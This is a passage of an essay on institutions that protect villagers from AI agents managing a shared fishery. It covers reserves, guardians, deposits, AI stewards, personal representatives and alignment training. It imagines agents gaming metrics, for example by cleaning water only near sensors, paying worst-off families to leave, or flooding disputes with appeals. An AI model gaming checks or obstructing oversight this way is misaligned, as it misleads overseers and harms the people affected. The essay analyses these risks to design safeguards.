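| What if others ignore them? | Officials must explain their decisions in writing, and the guardians can go to court in the river's name | Public bodies must reply to recommendations but can reject them |

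Israel once had a more powerful commissioner for future generations, who could delay legislation, but the post was abolished after a single term. Two researchers cited this to the Welsh committee as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. It is only one case, but people who find a guardian inconvenient will want to get rid of it. If the villagers' guardian could suspend a new fishing quota until someone had tested the water, that power would have to come from a law that the agents and their operators could not repeal.

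### A share set aside first

The villagers would depend less on how persuasive a guardian was if the rules already guaranteed them what they needed. South Africa's *National Water Act, 1998* takes this approach. Its guiding principles recognise the basic human needs of present and future generations. The Act protects those needs through the Reserve, the quantity and quality of water required for purposes such as drinking, cooking and washing, and for the river's ecosystem. Farms, mines and factories share what remains. A family does not need a licence or a place on a water board to benefit.

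The human part of the Reserve is usually small. South African regulations set a basic supply at 25 litres per person a day. At that rate, the water diverted from the Whanganui catchment would supply nearly 59 million people. The ecosystem needs much more, and each river needs a scientific study to work out how much. *Policy Implementation for Water Resources Protection*, partly written by staff of the South African water department, tracks the progress of projects to set such protections. After a study is finished, somebody still has to measure the river's flow and make upstream users stop pumping when it falls too low.

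A reserve is still much easier to check than a duty to consider someone's interests. If the lake's rules told the agents to consider the villagers' water, an operator could comply by filing a statement that they had. To prove otherwise, the villagers would need to show how the agents had reached their decision. If the rules instead set a minimum stock of fish, a survey could show whether it had been met, regardless of the agents' motives, and two competent surveyors should get roughly the same answer.

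A minimum stock also determines who bears the cost of a bad year. Let S be the stock at the start of the year, F(S) its growth over the year and R the reserve. The most the agents may catch is

max[0, S + F(S) − R]

In the earlier example, the villagers needed a stock of 60, which grew by 9.6 a year. The table compares a reserve of 60 with a fixed yearly quota of 9.6.

| What happens | Growth that year | Catch allowed under the reserve | Stock afterwards with the reserve | Stock afterwards with the fixed quota |
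|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, stock of 60 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 60 | 60 |
| Disease halves the growth | 4.8 | 4.8 | 60 | 55.2 |
| A survey finds that the stock is only 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 50.4 |

Under the fixed quota, the agents keep their income in a bad year while the villagers lose their clean water. The reserve shifts the loss to the agents, who can probably bear it better. It would also give them a reason to keep the stock healthy, because they could not fish at all if the stock fell too far.

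The survey has to be accurate, or at least its readings have to be treated cautiously. If surveys can overstate the stock by up to 10%, the agents should stop fishing when the reading reaches 66, since the true figure could then be as low as 60. It also matters who pays the surveyor, because the agents would profit from a reading a few points too high.

A reserve also doesn't respond to how people are doing. It protects the water only as long as 60 fish are enough to control the algae. If the village grew, or the agents' boats began leaking fuel, the villagers could have no safe water even with plenty of fish. Someone would need the authority to revise the figure, and it couldn't be the agents alone. If they could repeal the reserve by majority vote, as Rehm's agents could repeal their laws, it would last only until most of them wanted more fish.

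### Plots at the tail end of the canal

The *zanjeras*, irrigation groups of the northern Philippines, gave their officials a personal reason to look after the worst-placed land. Ostrom describes in *Governing the Commons* how the groups paid officials with the use of some plots at the tail end of the canal, where fields run dry first. An official's own crop therefore depended on water getting past everyone else's fields.

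The officials could have cheated by watering their own plots and leaving the neighbouring ones dry, but the neighbours would have seen it. The arrangement also required very little measurement. The leaders farmed at the bottom of the canal themselves, so nobody had to write a report on whether they had considered the farmers there.

An AI agent has no use for a plot of rice, so the simplest substitute is a deposit that each agent's operator loses if the villagers' water fails a test. In the earlier vote on quotas, a deposit worth more than the 4 tonnes each agent stood to gain would be enough if the test always detected the damage. As with fines, the deposit would have to be larger if the test sometimes missed the damage. The deposit would deter an agent only if the agent's objective included its operator's money.

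A closer equivalent would expose the agents or their operators to the same shortage. If agents governed an electricity grid, the computers they ran on could be on the circuit that loses power first. At the lake, the operators' staff could drink from the villagers' supply. People would look for ways around this, such as installing a backup generator or bringing bottled water.

The measure also has to reflect the worst-off people. Suppose five hamlets take their water from different parts of the lake, and the agents are choosing between two policies.

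| Policy | Days of safe water per month in each hamlet | Average | Worst hamlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 30, 30, 30, 0 | 24 | 0 |
| B | 22, 22, 22, 22, 22 | 22 | 22 |

A bonus based on the average would favour policy A, which leaves one hamlet with no safe water, while a bonus based on the worst-off hamlet would favour policy B. The second bonus is closer to the approach of the *zanjeras*, whose officials had plots where the water arrived last.

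Any measured target creates an incentive to game it, a problem often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, and capable agents may be very good at it. They could purify only the water around each sensor, or pay the families in the worst hamlet to move away, which would raise the lowest score without making any water cleaner. Random testing helps with the first trick. Suppose the agents clean only three of ten taps. They will always pass if they know which two an inspector will test, but if the inspector picks two at random, both will be clean only one time in 15.

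Random testing would not stop the agents from paying people to leave, and no list of precautions is likely to cover every trick. It would help to let the villagers choose some of the test sites and demand a test when the water tastes wrong. Holding the deposit for several years would also deter damage that appears slowly.

### An AI steward

Frequent testing is dull work that people tend to neglect, and an AI system could do much of it. Hu (2026), in *Kami of the Commons*, asks what would happen if every commons had its own AI steward. In Japan's Shinto tradition, *kami* are spirits that inhabit places such as rivers and forests. Hu imagines the steward looking after a place continuously and adapting how it applies the community's rules as conditions change.

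Fifteen people explored the idea at a three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in January 2026. They designed stewards for family life, for the Internet Archive and for sharing out a community's resources, then attacked their own designs. The group that worked on community resources found that its steward would have to decide what counts as a basic need, and that the answer varies from place to place. A steward at the lake would likewise have to decide whether the villagers' needs included fish to eat as well as clean water.

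Other problems concern control. Hu warns that a steward designed by a company would serve the company, and one designed by a majority could neglect the minority. The community would therefore have to govern its steward, which would take some of the attention the steward was supposed to save. A steward might also hold money and cryptographic keys that the people it served could not see. Because people belong to several commons at once, their stewards could also conflict. Hu proposes that such disputes be visible and auditable, and that people always be able to leave.

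The workshop was too small and short to show how a steward would perform, and Hu calls the work a provocation rather than an empirical study, though it does suggest where the difficulties lie. Software could track the villagers' welfare better than a part-time human guardian could, because it could check every tap every day. But it would be no more able to block a rule, and whose interests it served would depend on who could change its instructions. The right to leave is also worth less to villagers with nowhere else to get water.

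### A representative for each villager

Each villager could instead have a personal AI representative that read the agents' proposals, explained them and argued against the harmful ones. The villager could choose and dismiss it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Jan Kulveit co-wrote, recommends developing such AI delegates. But in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit argues that they would not be enough, even if each one were perfectly loyal.

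Kulveit's reason is that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could pay for more capable ones. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but both sides still depend on human brains, so an individual can sometimes outwit the cleverest person the company employs. He expects this protection to disappear when the company's thinking runs on much more computing power than the individual can afford.

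Limiting everyone to equally capable systems would not fully solve the problem, because a company's many AI systems can share information and pursue one goal, while the representatives of a thousand people must reconcile a thousand sets of goals. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. He would still rather people had personal representatives, which he thinks would help somewhat.

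Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about representatives and, according to Kulveit, has recommended them as one of the best approaches. The villagers might also do better than Kulveit's argument suggests. They want much the same thing from the lake, so they could share one representative. If 500 villagers each paid $20 a month, they would have $10,000 a month to spend on it. Greater intelligence is also less of an advantage when the dispute is about a simple public fact, such as whether the stock is below 60.

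The operators could respond by having their agents complicate the dispute. The agents could challenge the survey method, propose hundreds of exceptions and appeal every ruling, and the villagers' representative would have to answer each time. This is another argument for simple rules with few exceptions. Kulveit admits that his view is partly a bet, because nobody has a good theory of what happens when AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another. His research group tried to study this experimentally but had to cut the work almost to nothing for lack of funding.

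A representative's formal powers may matter more than its ability. In Ali's bargaining games, giving every group a veto stopped the kind of harmful offers that majority rule let through, although the same model represented all the groups. A villagers' representative would not need to be especially clever if it could block any catch that would take the stock below the reserve, but if it could only submit comments, it might write excellent ones and still lose every vote.

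### Training agents to care about outsiders

Developers could also try to train the agents to care more about the villagers. In the earlier voting condition, this would raise the weight that the middle voter gives to the villagers' interests. If the training worked, the agents would look for harms that no sensor measured and vote against harmful rules that no guardian had noticed. But an agent trained to behave well in one setting may not do so in another.

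Some evidence is encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes experiments on older versions of the company's Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that resembled the test improved a model's score on that test but not on separate audits.

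This suggests that developers are more likely to succeed by explaining why outsiders matter, in many different settings, than by relying on thousands of practice examples about lakes. An agent could learn to protect the villagers in those examples without learning to protect a town that shares its electricity grid.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from people who study the models' internals. It is consistent with the earlier results, since some methods can generalize well to a particular test even though most do not generalize far.

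The lake would be a hard case because the agents would work for operators who wanted profit, the damage would build up slowly, and the villagers might never appear in the agents' instructions. A useful test would reproduce those conditions. Experimenters could put the agents in a simulated fishery, mention the villagers' water only in a routine data file, and see whether any agent raised the problem before the vote. They could then repeat the test with a different resource and a different kind of harm.

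Even if the training worked, the villagers would have no control over it. The developer decides what to train, and the operator decides which model to use. An operator whose agents refused a profitable quota could replace them with less considerate ones, unless the fishing licence required every agent on the lake to pass the same test.
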